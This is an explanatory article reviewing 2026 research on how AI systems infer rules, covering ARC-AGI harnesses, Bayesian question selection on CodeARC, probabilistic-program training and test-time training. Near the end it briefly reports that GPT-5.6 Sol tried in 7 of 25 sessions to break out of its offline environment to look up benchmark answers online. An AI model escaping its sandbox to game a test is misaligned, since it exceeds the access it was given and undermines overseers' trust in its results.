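Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from less than a dollar to about $30. Some systems refined English instructions instead of code, and one prizewinning network with only 7 million parameters repeatedly revised a draft of the output grid.

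### Schema: writing the game as a program

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a system that builds up a program of each ARC-AGI-3 game during play. The model first turns the coloured grid into objects and variables, such as a red block in column 4, then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them. Schema tests the program against the record of past moves and uses it to plan the next ones.

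For example, the program might move the red block one column to the right whenever the player presses a certain key. If the block stops at a grey cell in the real game, the prediction fails, and the model has to add a rule about walls.

Because ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the real game, the model can try a thousand moves in its own program for free.

On the 25 public games, Schema scored about 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using Fable 5 in place of Opus 4.8 or more reasoning effort for Sol. They counted the higher score, so the reruns could only raise the totals.

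ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a similar system, OPINE-World, in which one agent plays while another rewrites the program and looks for cases that break it. It scored 78.4% on the public games. Another entry, which keeps its account of the game in Python files, scored 19.8%, so writing the rules as code doesn't guarantee a high score.

### Does the model have to write a program?

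Schema combines several ideas, and its score doesn't show which of them matter. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested three of them by adding one at a time to the same coding agent.

| Version | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Textual | Keep a written description of the game |
| Executable | Also keep a program that simulates the game |
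| Simplification | Also replace special cases with shared rules when prompted |
| Verification | Also make the program reproduce every recorded screen exactly |

Even the textual agent could write and run small programs whenever it wanted. It just didn't have to maintain a simulation of the game.

Rodionov ran each version once on each public game, using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The version with verification did best in all four settings, sometimes narrowly, but it used far more computing. Requiring a program without the other two additions didn't always help. With GPT-5.5, the textual version did better than the executable one at both levels of effort. Using a better model or more reasoning effort often mattered more than changing the version.

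It is hard to say how much of the last version's lead comes from checking the program, because its agent also received templates and ready-made testing programs that the others didn't have. A program that matches past screens exactly may still be wrong about new ones, as with the program that rewrote names.

The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol hardly needed these additions. At its highest reasoning effort, the textual version finished every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with verification scored higher still and also finished every level at the next lower effort setting. However, these games were public before Sol came out, and Rodionov didn't test private ones.

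### Choosing the most informative observation

When a system can ask for more observations, it can calculate which one is likely to be most useful. Bayesian methods do this by keeping a probability for each candidate rule. The expected information gain of trying an input x is

EIG(x) = H(rule | D) − Σ_y P(y | x, D) × H(rule | D, x → y)

D is the set of observations so far, and y runs over the possible outputs. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

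H = −Σ p log₂ p

The formula takes the present uncertainty about the rule and subtracts the average uncertainty that would remain after seeing the output.

Suppose "A+C" and "B+C" are the only rules left after [3,3,7] → [10,10,7], and each has a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit. For the input [4,4,2], both rules predict 6 in the first two places, so the output can't change their probabilities and the information gain is 0. For [3,4,7], one rule predicts 10 and the other 11. Either output eliminates one rule and reduces the entropy to 0, so the gain is 1 bit and [3,4,7] is the better choice.

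If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the same input would have an expected gain of only 0.47 bits, because the system is already fairly sure of the answer. This is reasonable if the 0.9 is justified, but otherwise the system will undervalue the observation that could correct it.

Chan and Cotterell's method, which uses a language model's probabilities as the prior, chooses its inputs this way. The model first writes 64 programs that might fit the starting examples. The method groups programs that give the same outputs on a set of test inputs, then picks the input with the highest expected gain and gets the true output for that input. It discards programs that gave a different output, and the model writes new ones if too few remain. The search ends when one group has more than half of the total probability.

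Chan and Cotterell also prove a limit on the number of questions. If the correct group starts with probability p, no more than one half, and every answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits, the search needs at most

⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With p = 1/1,000 and γ = 1, that is 9 questions. The search can still end on the wrong program if the prior favours a wrong group that also fits all the answers.

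### Results on CodeARC

Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, the benchmark of hidden Python functions. The functions are 2 to 74 lines long, and the test replaces their names to avoid revealing what they do. They compared the method with the benchmark's own agent, which used the same language models but let them choose the inputs and decide when to stop. Each method could see up to 30 examples. The table shows results for five of the six models when they started with ten examples.

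| Model | Agent, % correct | Bayesian method, % correct | Agent, examples seen | Bayesian method, examples seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6 | 32.2 | 27.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.9 | 41.5 | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 11.3 | 33.2 | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 23.7 |

Olmo gained the most, 22 percentage points, while Ministral did worse than with the agent. The models saved the most examples when they started with only one. With that start, Qwen2.5 7B needed 9.0 examples on average, compared with 19.5 for the agent.

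Little of the improvement in accuracy came from choosing the best questions. With one starting example, Olmo scored 6.3% with the agent. It scored 15.9% when it wrote 64 programs and took one from the most probable group, without asking any questions. Asking questions at random raised this to 24.3%. Choosing them by expected gain gave 24.1%, but needed about one fewer example per function. Across all six models, how the questions were chosen changed accuracy by at most 6 points.

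The prior was the bigger limit. Depending on the model, 13% to 49% of the searches in the one-example setting failed because none of the programs the model wrote fitted the answers. Another 34% to 63% settled on a wrong program. For every model, the group with the highest initial probability was correct far less often than that probability implied. This overconfidence is especially harmful because of the stopping rule, which ends the search before the first question if a model gives a wrong group an initial probability of 0.9.

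Writing more programs improved accuracy, which was still rising at 256 programs per round in a smaller test. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much a far stronger model would gain. The method also needs the probabilities a model assigns to its own text, which companies may not make available.

### Keeping several hypotheses as evidence arrives

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to imitate how people learn rules. Each hypothesis has an English description and a Python program. Shorter descriptions get a higher prior, and the program determines how well the hypothesis fits the observations. After each new observation, a language model revises some of the hypotheses. The method then reweights them all, dropping unlikely ones and duplicating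 likely ones.

The method was better than an earlier program at predicting which of 250 operations on lists of numbers people would find hard, even though it generated only five new hypotheses per observation and the earlier program tried up to 500,000. It also gave the closest match to people's progress from one example to the next on 70 of the 100 easier operations.

The method also reproduces some human mistakes. People who are told that 30, 31 and 33 belong to a group tend to think of numbers around 30, and they keep this idea after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. An exact Bayesian calculation would give the same answer for either order. The method's answer depends on the order because it keeps a limited number of hypotheses and may discard the right one before the evidence for it arrives.

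The method can also choose its own experiments. In the game Zendo, players build arrangements of coloured shapes to find out which ones follow a hidden rule. The language model suggests arrangements, and the method picks the one with the highest expected information gain. The method predicted people's answers better than a Bayesian program designed for this game.

A model can match people without being good at finding rules, though. In Zendo, extra computing eventually made the match worse. Piriyakulkij and colleagues deliberately avoided reasoning models, partly because those models' training favours a single best answer over a range of plausible ones. A shopping assistant built on the same principle is better evidence of practical value. Compared with ordinary prompting, it asked more informative questions and was more likely to find the product a customer wanted, although it only had to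 choose from a fixed list.

### Training on probabilistic programs

One way to improve a model's poor probabilities is to train it on better ones. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent short scenarios, such as a series of matches in which a strong player loses once. A model then wrote a program for each scenario that described how skill and luck might produce the results. Running the program gave a probability for every possible answer to questions such as how strong the player is. The dataset has nearly 15,000 scenarios about sports, healthcare and other subjects, with about 60,000 questions.

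They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B to reproduce these probabilities by minimising

L = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the program's probability for answer k and qₖ is the model's. Suppose the program gives a player's strength a 20% chance of being 60, 50% of being 65 and 30% of being 70. The loss is lowest when the model gives the same three percentages. A simpler version of the training used only the rounded average, 66, and did worse on outside benchmarks.

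Training made the models' estimates much closer to the programs', even for kinds of scenario they hadn't seen. But the programs' estimates aren't necessarily right, because they depend on assumptions about details the scenarios leave open, such as how much luck matters in a match. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates were further from the programs' than the untrained Llama's were, which may reflect those assumptions as much as Gemini's ability.

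Human judgments are a better check. On new sports scenarios, the R² between Llama's answers and people's rose from 0.509 to 0.775 after training, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Running programs written for the same scenarios gave 0.769, so the trained model by itself matched people's answers about as well as the programs did.

On outside benchmarks, the accuracy gains were mostly small. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 60.0% to 61.2%. Its calibration improved more, with the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy falling from 28 to 11 percentage points. But rescaling the model's confidence without this training reduced the gap to 10, and combining training with rescaling reduced it to 7. The study didn't test whether the training helps a model find programs, as on CodeARC.

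### Training models to state the rule

In *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to state a rule before using it. Their tasks are ambiguous without examples. For instance, a picture might show two numbers with a question mark between them, and the model has to infer from other pictures whether to add, subtract or multiply.

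A method called ERIM creates training material by turning pictures into captions and having a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, work out the rules. It keeps QwQ-32B's reasoning only if the final answer is right and another model judges that the stated rule matches the intended one. The small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, is first trained on a mixture that includes this reasoning, then by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers in the right format.

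| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.7 |
| Examples with direct answers | 60.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 68.2 |
| ERIM | 72.3 |

Li, Jiang and colleagues credit the improvement to learning explicit rules. The table only partly supports this, because reinforcement learning alone, without examples of correctly stated rules, produced 18.5 points of the 22.6-point improvement. It also scored slightly higher than ERIM on one task, reading clocks. However, reinforcement learning made the model reason before answering, so the model may have begun to state rules anyway.

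Prompting the untrained model for a rule was much less effective. The model then scored about 40% on both sets of tests, while ERIM scored 78.5% on one and 61.9% on the other.

The training also changed how the model used examples. On a task of judging whether two pictures match, seeing one example lowered the original model's score from 67.7% to 52.1%, close to guessing, but raised the trained model's score from 64.2% to 76.3%.

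### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training updates a network's weights using the examples in the puzzles it has to solve. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that starts with random weights and trains on the practice puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles, without seeing the test answers. Along with each puzzle's grids, the network receives a list of numbers learned for that puzzle.

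Suppose a puzzle has three examples. The network is trained to produce each output from its input, and the puzzle's list of numbers comes to represent what the examples have in common. The network then receives the test input with the same list and produces an output. It never writes the rule down, so nobody can read it or run it as a program.

Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde notes that the practice puzzles include every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles, so the network mostly has to recombine concepts it has already seen. It still learned those concepts from only about a thousand puzzles, far less data than a language model is trained on.

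### Is the gain in the model or in the machinery around it?

The best evidence that a model's setup matters comes from running the same model in different ways. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Setup | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's two memory settings | 38.3 |
| A plain coding environment | 73.7 |
| Schema, with weak games rerun | 95.4 |
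| Rodionov's agent with verification | about 99 |

The amount of reasoning also varied between these tests, but Sol's weights were the same in all of them. On CodeARC, a search method made up for a large difference in model size. With ten starting examples, Qwen2.5 7B scored 32.2% with the Bayesian method, while the 32B version scored 29.9% with the ordinary agent.

The developer Jeremy Berman produced the result for the plain coding environment. *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that he gave models a command for making moves, a log of what had happened and a place to write code, but no instructions to build a simulation or a search program. Claude Opus 5 still wrote 269 programs, totaling nearly 12,700 lines of code, and scored 96.2%. It wrote a program to read the screen in all 25 games, search functions in 23 and working simulators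 in 9. The run cost $540.

The article compares this with Opus 5's official score of 30.2%, which comes from the private games. It also claims that the model couldn't have looked up the answers because the games are new. But the public games had been available since March, and in 7 of 25 sessions Sol tried to get out of its offline environment to look for answers online, which Opus 5 never did.

The same experiment is also evidence that the model itself matters. Sol had the same tools as Opus 5 but scored 22.5 points lower and used about three times as many moves. In Rodionov's comparisons, a better model often helped more than an extra requirement. ARC Prize also reported a score for GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness that was much higher than Sol's.

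Tufa Labs reached a similar conclusion while building an early prizewinning entry for the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its gains to better base models and the ability to read images, and found that hand-made tools made results worse. The entry still depends on some added software, which lets a 27-billion-parameter model write code and removes old messages so that the model can keep playing.

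The rise in winning scores in the ARC-AGI-2 competition is harder to interpret. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and adapting to the puzzles during the test, but entrants could also use newer open models in 2026, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the methods and how much from the models. Case and Danger combined their non-neural program search with the neural system that won in 2025 and scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which suggests that the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

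The strongest models now seem to benefit most from fairly general tools, such as a memory of what happened and a way to run code. Models like Opus 5 can build much of the rest themselves. Weaker models gain more from a prescribed search, but the search can only choose among the rules they propose. On CodeARC, Chan and Cotterell found that once the correct program was among the candidates, every method of choosing questions identified it within a few tries.
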